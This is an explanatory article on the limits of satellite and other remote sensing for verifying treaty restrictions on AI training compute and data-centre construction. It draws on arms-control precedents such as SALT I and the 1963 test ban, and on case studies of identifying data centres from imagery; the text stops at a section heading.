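# Limits of remote sensing for verifying restrictions on AI development

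## What is being restricted, and what can be seen from outside

Remote sensing is the measurement of objects from a distance, usually with instruments on satellites or aircraft. In arms control, verification means checking that the other parties to an agreement are keeping it. States have used remote sensing for verification since the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union counted each other's missile launchers from orbit and promised, in treaties such as SALT I (1972), not to interfere with each other's means of doing so. In the past few years, researchers and campaigners have proposed agreements under which states would limit how they develop artificial intelligence (AI). These proposals again raise the question of how much one state can check about another without entering its territory.

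Treaty drafters have reason to care about what can be seen from outside. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which left out underground nuclear explosions because they were hard to detect. The paper is a full draft treaty on AI, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns for a halt to the development of superhuman AI.

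### Training, inference and computing power

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training is the computation that sets these weights. Chips run examples through the model, measure how far each output is from the desired one, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. The largest training runs repeat this for weeks or months. Inference is running the finished model to produce outputs, such as a chatbot's replies.

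Training and inference both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, so they run on the same chips, typically graphics processors such as Nvidia's H100 and its successors. This makes it harder to restrict one while permitting the other. MIRI's *Summary* of its verification research considers the case of a chip owner who claims to be doing only inference. Because most chips that run AI can also train it, other states would need some way to test the claim. A few companies now sell chips specialised for inference. MIRI expects these to be poor at training but thinks a determined state might still be able to use them for it.

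Training and inference differ in the traffic between chips. In a large training run, thousands of chips work on one model and constantly exchange results at high speed, while a finished model can answer a question using only a few chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests wiring chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links out of it. Inference would still work, but large training runs would become inefficient. Someone would have to inspect the wiring. The distinction between training and inference is also less clear than the definitions suggest. In reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily, a model first produces many answers (inference) and then learns from how they are graded (training).

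Engineers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations on real numbers (FLOP) it takes. An H100 chip performs 989 trillion FLOP a second at 16-bit precision. A site's computing capacity is usually measured in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s that would match it.

These proposals restrict computing power in order to limit what AI models can do. Scher and colleagues write that they would prefer to limit capability directly, but no one can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. Larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models, a regularity known as scaling laws, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, gives this as the standard reason for thresholds in FLOP. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) adds the practical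 reason that chips are physical assets, so states can place checkable controls on them more easily than on data or algorithms.

A limit on training compute is an imperfect substitute for a limit on capability, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the FLOP required falls by a factor of three each year. On that trend, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take about 4 × 10^22 in three years. The threshold would have to keep falling just to hold capability constant, and as it fell, smaller and smaller sites would matter. This is why their draft bans some research on algorithms as well as large training runs.

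### Restrictions and thresholds

The most common proposal is a cap on the FLOP that any one training run may use. Two laws already have FLOP thresholds, although neither is a cap. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk" and places extra duties on its developer. The European Commission describes the figure as a way to capture the most advanced models. The threshold remains in the July 2026 consolidated text on the Commission's *Article 51* page, and the Commission can amend it as algorithms and hardware improve. California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP; developers above it must publish safety information and report serious incidents. In both cases the regulator learns the figure from the developer, a source that rival states would not have.

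Treaty proposals go further and prohibit training above the line, but they disagree widely on where to put it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* lists suggestions from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight published plans and found that only four set numbers: one each by Scher and colleagues, Al Ramiah and colleagues, and Miotti and colleagues, and the revised text of Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023). The strictest and loosest suggestions differ by a factor of a million.

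| Law or proposal | Threshold | What follows above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Extra duties for the developer |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Duties to publish and report |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | Ban |
| | 10^23 FLOP | Ban on further training of models that predate the agreement |
| | 10^22 FLOP | Advance approval and monitoring |
| | 16 H100e | Chips must sit in a declared, monitored site |
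| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | Ban |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP, or 10^19 FLOP per second | Ban, with licences required from 10^25 FLOP |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP, or 10^20 FLOP per second | Ban, with licences required from 10^25 FLOP |

Some existing models exceed the proposed ban's threshold of 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and Scher and colleagues counted 50 to 100 models above their threshold by mid-2025. They deliberately set it low, partly to leave a margin for better algorithms.

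Their draft also requires every state to declare any cluster above 16 H100e within 120 days, listing the location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers of the chips, and to update the register every 90 days. The threshold is 16 because 16 H100s, at 8-bit precision and half their theoretical speed, would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so an undeclared cluster of that size could not practically break the ban. On the same assumptions, a site with 10,000 H100e would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 28 hours, 10^25 in twelve days and 10^26 in about four months. Chips in separate places count as one cluster if fast enough network links join them or if they work together on one job.

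Other restrictions apply to the buildings. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) considers limits on the form, size, number and location of large data centres. The table's caps on FLOP per second are in effect size limits, since 10^20 FLOP per second is about 100,000 H100e and 10^19 is about 10,000. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100e draw about 10 megawatts (MW), so the two caps correspond to roughly 100 MW and 10 MW of electrical load for chips of the H100's generation. Newer chips do more computation per watt, so a limit set in megawatts permits more computing every year.

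A construction freeze is simpler still, and it is the only restriction on the list that has recently been tried, though only inside the United States. In July 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul of New York ordered a pause of up to a year on environmental permits for large data centres (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order*, 2026). According to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers*, the pause covers incomplete applications to build or expand sites that use, or could use, at least 50 MW. Several cities have taken similar steps. Greenwood (2026), in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*, cites a count by the election site Ballotpedia in which voters backed tighter controls in 46 of the 47 local measures they had decided in 2026 by November 4. The motives were mostly concerns about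 electricity, water and noise, and permit offices enforce these rules using their own files. A freeze between countries would need the same kind of limit on construction, but a different way to monitor compliance.

Two further restrictions apply to existing sites. The first is a shutdown of named sites. Scher and colleagues would require states to power off any chips whose use nobody can verify, with inspectors or approved devices continually confirming that they stay off. The second is a ban on training that still allows inference, which their draft implements through the FLOP limits and permission to keep running existing models. This is politically the most attractive arrangement, because people would keep the AI services they already have. It is also the hardest to verify, because the verifier must determine what the chips are calculating, rather than just whether a building is going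 up, as in a construction freeze, or whether it is running, as in a shutdown.

### Optical, radar and thermal images

Optical satellites record sunlight reflected from the ground, in visible colours and the near infrared. The EU's Sentinel-2 satellites photograph nearly all land at 10 metres per pixel about every five days, and the images are free. The company Planet covers most land close to daily at about 3 metres. The sharpest commercial satellites reach about 30 centimetres, but they photograph the places that customers order, so a given site may have many images or almost none. Wasil and colleagues expect sub-metre images to show specialised cooling units and the movement of computing equipment. Optical cameras cannot see through cloud or in darkness, and they record only the outside of a building.

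Radar satellites send out microwave pulses and record the strength and timing of the echoes. Synthetic-aperture radar combines the echoes from a stretch of orbit to get the sharpness of a much longer antenna. Microwaves pass through cloud and need no daylight, so radar can collect images on schedule when bad weather may block optical cameras for weeks. The EU's Sentinel-1 satellites record detail of roughly 5 by 20 metres every six to twelve days, and commercial operators offer about 25 centimetres to order. The images take practice to read because they have no colour, metal and sharp corners look bright, and smooth tarmac looks dark. Radar is well suited to tracking construction, and comparing echo timing between passes can reveal ground that has sunk by a centimetre or less. It does not measure heat, so a running data centre looks much the same as it would switched off.

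Thermal infrared cameras record the heat radiation that surfaces give off. This radiation has a wavelength of around 10 micrometres, some twenty times that of visible light, which limits how sharp the images can be. The smallest detail a telescope can separate is about 1.22 × wavelength × altitude ÷ mirror width. From 600 kilometres up, a mirror 1.1 metres wide can separate details of about 33 centimetres in visible light and about 7 metres in thermal infrared. Most thermal cameras in orbit are coarser than that. The American satellites Landsat 8 and 9 record heat at 100 metres per pixel and together pass over a given place every eight days, normally in mid-morning. The British company SatVu launched a satellite with pixels of about 3.5 metres in 2023, but it failed that December.

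Wasil and colleagues call infrared imaging "particularly promising" for finding concealed data centres, because chips give off heat that is difficult to mask. That heat has to leave the building, but a satellite may not detect it. By Koopmanschap and Barten's figure, a site of 10,000 H100e can fit into roughly 2,000 square metres. This is a fifth of one Landsat thermal pixel, so the camera averages the site with its surroundings. Infrared imaging therefore seems more promising for very large sites than for small ones.

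Satellites may also pass over a site too rarely to catch a violation. That same site could finish a 10^24 FLOP run in little more than a day, and the whole violation could fall between two Landsat passes. Satellites are much better at detecting buildings, which take months to put up and then stay for years, than training runs. Governments keep the performance of their own reconnaissance satellites secret, so public figures probably understate what the United States or China can record.

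### Outside observation and the published verification plans

Outside observation means satellite, aerial or other sensing that needs no consent, equipment or people at the observed site. "Outside observation alone" excludes on-site inspectors, meters on power lines or chips, registries of who holds which chips, cloud providers' customer records, and informants. It also excludes public documents such as building permits and company announcements. Analysts of data centres rely heavily on these, but a state hiding a site has no reason to publish them.

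Remote sensing is narrower than the treaty term "national technical means", which Scher and colleagues use to include computer intrusion and intercepted signals, and Wasil and colleagues use to include whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Aerial photography is a borderline case. Aircraft and drones can record centimetre-scale detail from oblique angles, but Koopmanschap and Barten note that a state can close its airspace to them, which leaves satellites as the instrument that needs no permission.

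Hardly any proposals rely on satellites alone. Wasil and colleagues, in the earliest of the broad surveys, described ten verification methods. A state can use five of them unilaterally, including remote sensing, while the other five need access to sites or rules about chips. They named ways to evade each unilateral method, which for remote sensing were underground construction and concealed cooling. A few months later, Scher and Thiergart recommended following the chips through their supply chain "rather than hoping to detect secret data centers", because covert sites may be hard to find, new training methods let many data centres act as one, and a handful of companies make the chips.

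*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification, each meant to work even if the others fail: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. It lists satellite images only afterwards, among "less robust" supplements. That ranking seems reasonable for checking which models, data and code a state has used, but it might be different for a construction freeze. Harack and colleagues (2025) argue that unilateral methods can show the broad shape of what a state is doing, such as its investment in computing and power. They consider these methods of limited use for verifying rules about computations, because one state cannot reliably learn the details of another's computations. They judge that rules on data-centre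 computing cannot be verified today, but could be after perhaps five years of serious work on cooperative methods.

Of the eight plans that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, six include satellite surveillance, and all six include on-site inspectors and a registry of chip locations. They also found that the plans focus more on monitoring known chips than on finding hidden ones, which is the task satellites are best suited to.

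In nuclear safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency uses satellite images to check what states tell it and to plan inspections, alongside material accounting and environmental sampling. AI verifiers would be at a disadvantage. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that border guards can detect nuclear material because it is radioactive, while AI chips give off nothing comparable.

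## What outside observation must show for an agreement to rest on it

A government that has satellite images must still decide what they show and whether it matters. *Public and National Technical Means in the Digital Age* (Ulrich, Bidwell and colleagues, 2019) uses "monitoring" for collecting information about compliance and "verification" for the policy judgement about whether a state has broken the rules and how serious the breach is. Governments do not usually demand certainty before making that judgement. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, aims for timely detection of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material, as Panda (2026) describes in *Trust, but P(verify)*. Inspectors working to that standard can miss small amounts, but they must catch large ones early enough for other states to act.

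### Five questions

Outside observation would have to offer a similar kind of assurance before states could rely on it to check restrictions on AI. Whether it does depends on five questions:

1. Does a violation leave a mark that is visible from outside?
2. Is the mark larger than the error of measurement?
3. Do lawful activities leave the same mark?
4. Would other states see the mark in time to respond?
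5. Can a violator stay below the detection floor, meaning the smallest site or activity that the method finds reliably?

Large warships passed this test between the two world wars. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, point out that the Washington and London naval treaties limited them without inspections. Shipyards built battleships in the open over several years, so spies and newspapers would report a new one long before it could fight, giving rivals time to build their own. Nothing in civilian use looked much like a battleship. Spies could not detect a small excess in tonnage, but governments thought that hardly mattered, and a large excess would soon be noticed.

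The same powers discussed limits on military aircraft and agreed on none. Aircraft were not especially hard to see, but factories making civilian planes could switch quickly to military ones. American officials ruled out limits because no one could verify where the civilian industry ended and the military one began. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general dilemma of states that want to curb a technology's military use without giving up its civilian value. AI chips are an acute case because the same chips train and run models.

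Measurement error matters most when a rule sets a numerical limit. If analysts can estimate a site's capacity only to within 30%, they cannot show that it is 10% over its limit. Negotiators can allow for this by prohibiting only increases large enough to measure. SALT I, for instance, barred the superpowers from enlarging their missile silos "significantly", according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*.

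The detection floor must be lower when a small violation would matter more. Coe and Vaynman argue that a limit of 100 nuclear warheads needs less close monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden warheads change the balance of power much less when a state openly has 100 already. The warning must also come early enough for other states to carry out their planned response, which might take weeks for sanctions and years for a rival building programme.

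### False alarms

Because violations are rare, lawful activity that resembles them can account for most of the sites that analysts flag, even when error rates are low. Suppose that analysts have a list of 1,000 sites that might be undeclared AI data centres, and that exactly one is. Their method flags 90% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of lawful sites. It would therefore flag about 50 of the 999 lawful sites, and a flagged site would be the violation only about 2% of the time (0.9 ÷ 50.9).

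Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer in a form that is easier to extend. Before any observation, the odds that a given site is the violation are 1 to 999. The method is 18 times as likely to flag a violation as a lawful site (90% ÷ 5%), so a flag raises the odds to 18 to 999, or about 1 to 55. Those odds are too low to support an accusation against another government, but the method is still useful because it cuts the number of sites that need a closer look from 1,000 to about 51.

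A second piece of evidence with the same error rates multiplies the odds by 18 again if it is independent of the first. The table shows the results of different rules for treating a site as suspect.

| Rule | Chance of catching the violation | False alarms | Chance that a suspect site is the violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flag | 90% | 50 | 2% |
| Two flags out of two | 81% | 2.5 | 24% |
| Three flags out of three | 73% | 0.1 | 85% |
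| At least two flags out of three | 97% | 7 | 12% |

Requiring more flags removes false alarms but misses more real violations. Requiring three flags out of three misses more than a quarter of real violations. Requiring two out of three misses very few, but it also flags about seven lawful sites that someone must then clear by other means.

All of this depends on the evidence being independent, and repeated images from one satellite often are not. A lawful factory that looks like a data centre because it has the same kind of cooling equipment on its roof will look like one again next month. If 40 of the 50 false alarms have a lasting cause like this, further passes will not remove them, and the chance that a flagged site is the violation will never rise much above 2%. A different kind of evidence, such as a power line too large for the factory's supposed product, is more likely to distinguish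 a factory from a data centre.

If errors vary at random from month to month, repeated screening helps only when analysts combine the results. A verifier who screened all the sites monthly and acted on any single flag would wrongly flag 46% of the lawful sites at least once within a year. Shortening the list of candidates works better. With 100 candidates instead of 1,000, a single flag would be correct about 15% of the time.

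### The test ban of 1963

Negotiators of a nuclear test ban faced this problem because many earthquakes shake the ground as strongly as an underground explosion does. In 1958 experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out what instruments could detect. According to Burr and Montford's *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003), the experts concluded that 170 control posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tons of TNT) and 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons. Soon afterwards new American data suggested that they had underestimated how hard it was to tell tests from earthquakes. The data were wrong, but they complicated the talks for some time.

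The Soviet Union argued that seismic equipment outside a country's borders was enough to verify a ban, according to the diplomatic history association ADST (2016). The United States and Britain wanted inspectors to visit the sites of ambiguous events. In the early 1960s the United States usually asked for 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory. Officials reached that number by sampling 20% of the unidentified seismic events there, which implies about 100 such events a year. By early 1963 the United States was asking for seven inspections and Khrushchev was offering three.

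Neither seven inspections nor three would have made detection likely. If the Soviet Union had hidden five tests among 100 unidentified events, and inspectors had picked events at random, seven inspections would have had a 31% chance of reaching at least one test, and three inspections a 14% chance. Inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious events, but the aim was always deterrence, and Kennedy was willing to consider five or six inspections. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), an essay on what arms control can teach designers of AI agreements, argues that both figures were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, rather than figures set by seismic experts.

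The inspected side also had reasons to resist inspections. Khrushchev regarded more than three a year as tantamount to spying, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. Burr and Montford quote his later admission in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". On 15 July 1963 he withdrew his offer of two or three. The Americans and British replied that they would settle for a ban in three environments without inspection, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on that day's meeting.

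The treaty that followed in August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect the other's explosions with its own equipment. It did not ban tests underground, where outsiders could not be sure what they had detected. The ban reduced radioactive fallout, but both superpowers continued developing weapons through routine underground tests.

People who agreed about the seismology could still disagree about whether a full test ban was worth having. *Seismic verification of underground explosions*, a paper from Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, calls a verifiable comprehensive ban a contradiction in terms, because no technology can rule out very small explosions. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, accepted that the treaty carried some risk of cheating but thought unrestricted testing was riskier. For a restriction on AI, too,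 the relevant comparison is between the violations that outside observation might miss and what states would do without an agreement.

### Why the strategic arms agreements limited launchers

Coe and Vaynman compare a failed American proposal of 1964 to freeze missile forces with the similar SALT I negotiations, which produced an agreement in 1972. They argue that the later talks succeeded because reconnaissance satellites had improved in the meantime, so the United States could drop its demand for inspections.

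SALT I limited launchers, meaning silos and submarine launch tubes, because satellites could not count missiles kept in factories and sheds. Silos were large, fixed and slow to build, and submarines were similarly hard to hide during construction. The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites* describes how confident American analysts had become. A 1968 intelligence report stated flatly that the Soviet Union had established no new intercontinental missile complexes in the past year, because analysts believed photographs from the CORONA satellites would have shown them.

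Launchers were convenient to count, but they were not what the two sides feared most. The agreement (reprinted in Aerospace Corporation, 2021) allowed both states to modernise and replace their missiles, and both went on to fit several warheads to each missile without exceeding the launcher limit. A cap on data-centre buildings would have the same weakness, because the chips and algorithms inside them could keep improving.

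American officials considered a ban on testing multiple-warhead missiles but could not define one that satellites and other sensors could check. A test of such a missile releases several objects that fall back through the atmosphere, and so did American spy satellites, which returned their film to Earth in capsules. In 1969 Colonel Lew Allen of the National Reconnaissance Office, which ran the satellites, examined the objects' time and place of release, drag, weight and propulsion, and concluded that none of these reliably distinguished a film capsule from a warhead.

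SALT I is thus a qualified precedent for an agreement that rests on outside observation. Officers at the reconnaissance office worried that the negotiators expected too much of their satellites. The two states also made observation easier. The Space Review reports an implied understanding during the talks that neither state would deliberately conceal its construction beyond its established practice. Under a rule against concealment, hiding a site is a violation whatever is inside.

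### What more assurance costs

Outside observation has a large advantage over inspection because the observed state gives up very little. In Coe and Vaynman's theory of arms control, a deal must be transparent enough for one state to detect the other's cheating, and secure enough that the information it reveals does not help the first state in a war or an arms race. Monitoring that makes a deal more transparent often makes it less secure. For example, inspectors who check a base for banned weapons also learn how to attack it. Where this trade-off is severe and outside monitoring is too weak to detect cheating, the theory predicts no deal.

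In their model, a deal without inspections is possible only if outside monitoring is good enough relative to the temptation to cheat. Leaving out the cost of cheating and the discounting of future gains, which are small in this setting, the condition is:

λ + τ(1 − λ) ≥ λ × G/S

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to cheat succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that outsiders notice an unsuccessful attempt in the same period. G is what the cheater gains by succeeding, compared with what it gets if the deal collapses, and S is the total value that the deal saves for both sides. Suppose G is five times S. If cheating has a 2% chance of succeeding in each period, monitors need an 8% chance of noticing a failed attempt. If cheating has a 10% chance, they need 44%, and at 20% they would have to notice every failed attempt. Violations that can succeed quickly therefore require much better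 monitoring, which is a serious problem for AI if a training run takes days. The model also assumes that monitors never raise false alarms. If they did, a state that complied would sometimes be punished anyway, so it would have less reason to comply.

States can sometimes verify an agreement while revealing less by designing narrower inspections. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty needed inspectors because it covered mobile launchers, which could move at night and escape satellites. The United States first proposed access to any missile-related site, but then decided it could not accept the same access to its own. The final arrangement put a sensor at the exit of one Soviet factory, which showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type and revealed little about other missiles.

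Daley thinks that the trade-off will be harder to manage for AI, because fixing one part of it can make another worse. His example is an agreement under which the United States and China declare and monitor every training run above a set amount of computing. Data centres and their power supplies are visible, and once they have been identified, an agreement could require logs of how their chips were used. But each added check may expose something valuable, and each attempt to limit that exposure leaves some doubt about compliance. Better AI tools for analysing the logs would catch more violations but also extract more secrets. Domestic opponents of the agreement could then point to the remaining doubt and demand still more access. His argument applies less to satellite monitoring, which happens whether or not a state signs an agreement, but satellites alone would not reduce the doubt.

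### Proving a violation and proving its absence

One clear image of an undeclared data centre could prove a violation, but no image can prove that a state has no such sites. How much a search that finds nothing should reassure a government depends on how likely the search was to find a site. Suppose a government thinks there is an even chance that a rival has a hidden site. It searches with a method that would find such a site 90% of the time, rules out any false alarms, and finds nothing. The chance that the site exists falls to about 9%. If the method would find the site only 30% of the time, the chance falls only to 41%. For a site below the method's detection floor, it hardly falls at all.

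It is hard to know which of these figures applies. Analysts can measure a method's success rate on sites they already know about, but those are mostly sites that nobody tried to hide. The 1968 report on Soviet missile complexes was credible because the complexes were large, CORONA covered huge areas, and analysts had years of experience of what new construction looked like.

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but in 2002 American intelligence agencies concluded that they were continuing. Coe and Vaynman write that this conclusion rested almost entirely on presumption. Iraq had hidden weapons work successfully before, so the agencies did not take the lack of evidence as a sign of compliance. Coe and Vaynman argue, against some other scholars, that inspections could have settled the question, because the Iraq Survey Group did settle it when it searched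 the country after the 2003 invasion. But inspections that thorough would have had to include Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that handled both weapons concealment and his personal security, while the United States was trying to overthrow him. Iraq obstructed inspectors mostly at such sites, and senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

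## Finding data centres in satellite images

Analysts looking for data centres usually start with a lead, such as a news story or a building permit, then use satellite images to find the exact site and confirm what is there. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, has done the most thorough public search. Its database covered 99 AI data centres in late November 2026, most of them in the United States. The computers at these sites can draw 15.7 gigawatts (GW), more than New York City uses at its peak.

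### From a lead to a confirmed site

Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists company announcements, news outlets, other databases and social media as sources of leads. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which charts the same data, adds permits and utilities' queues of customers waiting for a grid connection. In one case, a *New York Times* report alerted Epoch AI's analysts to Amazon data centres in Mississippi. After reading that some were in Madison County, they searched the county in Google Earth and saw a large area of freshly cleared land. Closer images showed buildings that could be data centres, and the analysts recognised them as Amazon's by comparing them with a site they had already identified in Indiana.

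Coarse images are enough for spotting cleared land. A site of 100,000 square metres covers about 1,000 pixels in a Sentinel-2 image, enough for an analyst to see bare earth appear and, months later, a roof go on. Cooling fans are far too small to show up, so analysts who need to see them buy images of 30 to 50 centimetres per pixel, in which the same site covers 400,000 to 1.1 million pixels. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study by a trained image analyst, gives 50 centimetres as the coarsest resolution at which the main features can be identified. Epoch AI prefers 30 centimetres or better, because its analysts count the fans on each cooling unit to estimate a site's power. Sharper images may become available. Quartz (2026) reports that Albedo Space holds a licence to collect images at 10 centimetres, although its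 first satellite, launched in 2025, did not deliver them at scale.

If a search of the images fails, Epoch AI uses AI tools to look for text, often a permit, that gives a more precise address. Analysts also find sites by accident. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in an Ohio business park, they found Amazon and Microsoft sites they had not known about.

Other researchers work from lists of addresses. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) covers the very large sites that companies such as Amazon and Google run. The study matched a commercial list of addresses to a public map with outlines of more than 64 million American buildings, then checked the matches against images. The images could confirm sites because such companies reuse standard designs and group their buildings on campuses. The paper warns that addresses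 go out of date or lead to the wrong building on a campus, and that the newest sites may not appear in the images or the map.

### What sets a data centre apart

Cooling equipment is the most useful feature, because engineers pack AI chips tightly together. A current rack of Nvidia chips draws more than 100 kilowatts in a cabinet about two metres tall, while a rack in an ordinary data centre commonly draws about 10. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains that fans and air conditioners cannot remove that much heat from so small a space. Liquid carries it away from the chips instead, and large machines release it outdoors. These are either cooling towers, which evaporate water, or air-cooled chillers, which work like refrigerators and blow outside air over their coils.

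Epoch AI looks for cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation, which connects the site to the grid. Its analysts find that this combination distinguishes modern AI data centres from warehouses and factories. The table draws on descriptions by Epoch AI and the Federation of American Scientists.

| Feature | Appearance from above | What can mislead an analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Data hall | Largest building on the site, with a flat, pale roof | Warehouses look much the same |
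| Cooling towers | Blocks in clusters, with large round fans on top | Many large commercial buildings have them |
| Air-cooled chillers | Boxes like shipping containers, with many small fans | The fans show clearly only in the sharpest images |
| Backup generators | Rows of narrow boxes without fans, beside the hall | Some of the largest sites have relatively few |
| Substation | Open grey lot with steel frames and transformers | It may stand indoors, or serve a neighbouring site |

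Warehouses are fairly easy to rule out. If a building is as large as a data hall but has only trucks and loading bays around its edges, it is probably a warehouse. Factories are harder to rule out because they may also need a large substation, cooling towers or both. So may other heavy users of electricity, such as cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an American government count of 137 such mines, some drawing as much as 500 MW.

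Analysts can also compare a building's cooling equipment with its size. Koopmanschap and Barten report that 43% of American commercial buildings above about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, against 3% of smaller ones. A site of 10,000 H100e needs a tall array of towers or large chillers but only a small building, so it has far more cooling than neighbours of the same size. This is good evidence about a building that an analyst is already examining, but it is less useful for searching a whole country. The United States has nearly six million commercial buildings, and 3% of them is well over 100,000. Most of those have only small rooftop units, but a person or a program has to check each one to confirm that.

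The signs used to identify data centres come mostly from American sites, and they differ elsewhere. An American substation usually stands in the open. In China, Epoch AI notes, builders often put it inside a plain rectangular building, so analysts have to look for cables coming out. The Federation of American Scientists also found indoor substations in the United Arab Emirates, and suggests that owners put them there to control temperature or reduce noise. Cables can also run underground, which leaves nothing to see between the substation and the hall. Some American sites depart from the pattern too. Part of Meta's Prometheus is in weatherproof tents, according to notes quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

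Verifying an AI agreement is also difficult because most data centres do not run AI, and Scher and Thiergart think satellite images are unlikely to show which ones do. The difference in heat helps somewhat. At Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, builders cleared three zones at the same time, but only two later got the amount of cooling that suggests AI. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* treats the third as an ordinary data centre. This seems reasonable when one company builds both kinds side by side, but when an ordinary data centre stands alone, analysts have nothing to compare it with.

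### Following construction

Optical images are most useful when an analyst already knows where a site is and wants to track its construction. The Federation of American Scientists tested this on a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. In October 2024 the builder, Khazna, announced that it had broken ground and that the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before the announcement shows the outline of the site and disturbed soil, so Khazna had broken ground as it claimed.

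Khazna's next claim does not match the satellite images. On 21 April 2025 the company reported that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and builders were apparently still laying concrete slabs in images from 28 May and 10 June. The steel frame was only nearing completion in late August, four months after the press release. The study allows that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". By April the company had also moved the end of its initial phase to December 2026, which fits the images much better than the original date.

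Images also showed that xAI had exceeded a limit on gas turbines at its Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. Local authorities had offered xAI permits for 15 temporary turbines, but aerial photographs commissioned by campaigners in the spring of 2025 showed 35. Residents complained, and xAI began to remove the extra turbines. By October a satellite image showed 12, within the 15 permanent turbines that the authorities had since approved. The Federation of American Scientists points out that a satellite could also have counted the original 35. The case was straightforward because the turbines stood outdoors and the permit said how many there should be. A treaty declaration could specify the permitted number of turbines, but it could not make them visible from above.

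Epoch AI has followed the Horinger campus in the same way. Land clearing began in October 2023. The first building was running by June 2025, the second by May 2026 and the third by August 2026, when the campus had an estimated 81,000 H100e. An outside observer had about 20 months to respond between the start of land clearing and the first building running, much longer than a training run of a few days allows. The warning can also be much shorter. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), the time from starting construction to reaching 1 GW ranged from one year to 3.6 years. Epoch AI also notes that xAI reportedly took 122 days to build its first Colossus cluster in a disused factory.

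### Searching without a lead

The Federation of American Scientists concludes that optical imagery is "not well suited for identifying data centers from scratch". Recent images are harder to obtain than archived ones, a finished site changes little from month to month, and the buildings may be too generic to recognise. For example, an image of the Ajman site from May 2024, five months before the announcement, shows some white storage units and two fenced construction yards next to a housing development. An analyst who did not know about the project would have had no reason to single out the site.

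Analysts also have many building sites to check. Arnold (2026), in *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed*, counts 831 places where data centres were under construction at the end of September 2025, with a combined capacity of more than 23 GW. The average is about 28 MW each, far smaller than the campuses in the news. Warehouses, factories and housing estates also start as cleared land, so they can look like data centres early in construction.

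Sharp images of a whole country would avoid the need for leads, but they are expensive. The Federation of American Scientists gives prices from roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. At $15, imaging China's 9.6 million square kilometres once would cost about $144 million. A government could afford that, and one with its own satellites would not pay by the square kilometre. Governments could also skip deserts and mountains with no heavy power lines. They would still need to repeat the survey every year or so to catch new construction, and have analysts or software examine the images.

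Epoch AI argues that companies cannot easily hide gigawatt-scale sites, because their cooling systems are large and visible from orbit. This conflicts less with the Federation's view than it seems to, because Epoch AI's claim is mostly about recognising data centres, while the Federation's doubts are mostly about deciding where to look. An analyst who sees a building surrounded by giant chillers can be fairly sure it is a data centre. Epoch AI adds that gigawatt-scale projects employ thousands of construction workers, any of whom may talk. Deciding where to look is probably a minor problem for a 1 GW site, since so much cleared land, new power infrastructure and cooling equipment would attract attention in almost any region, but it is most of the problem for a 20 MW site.

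### How much the best open search has found

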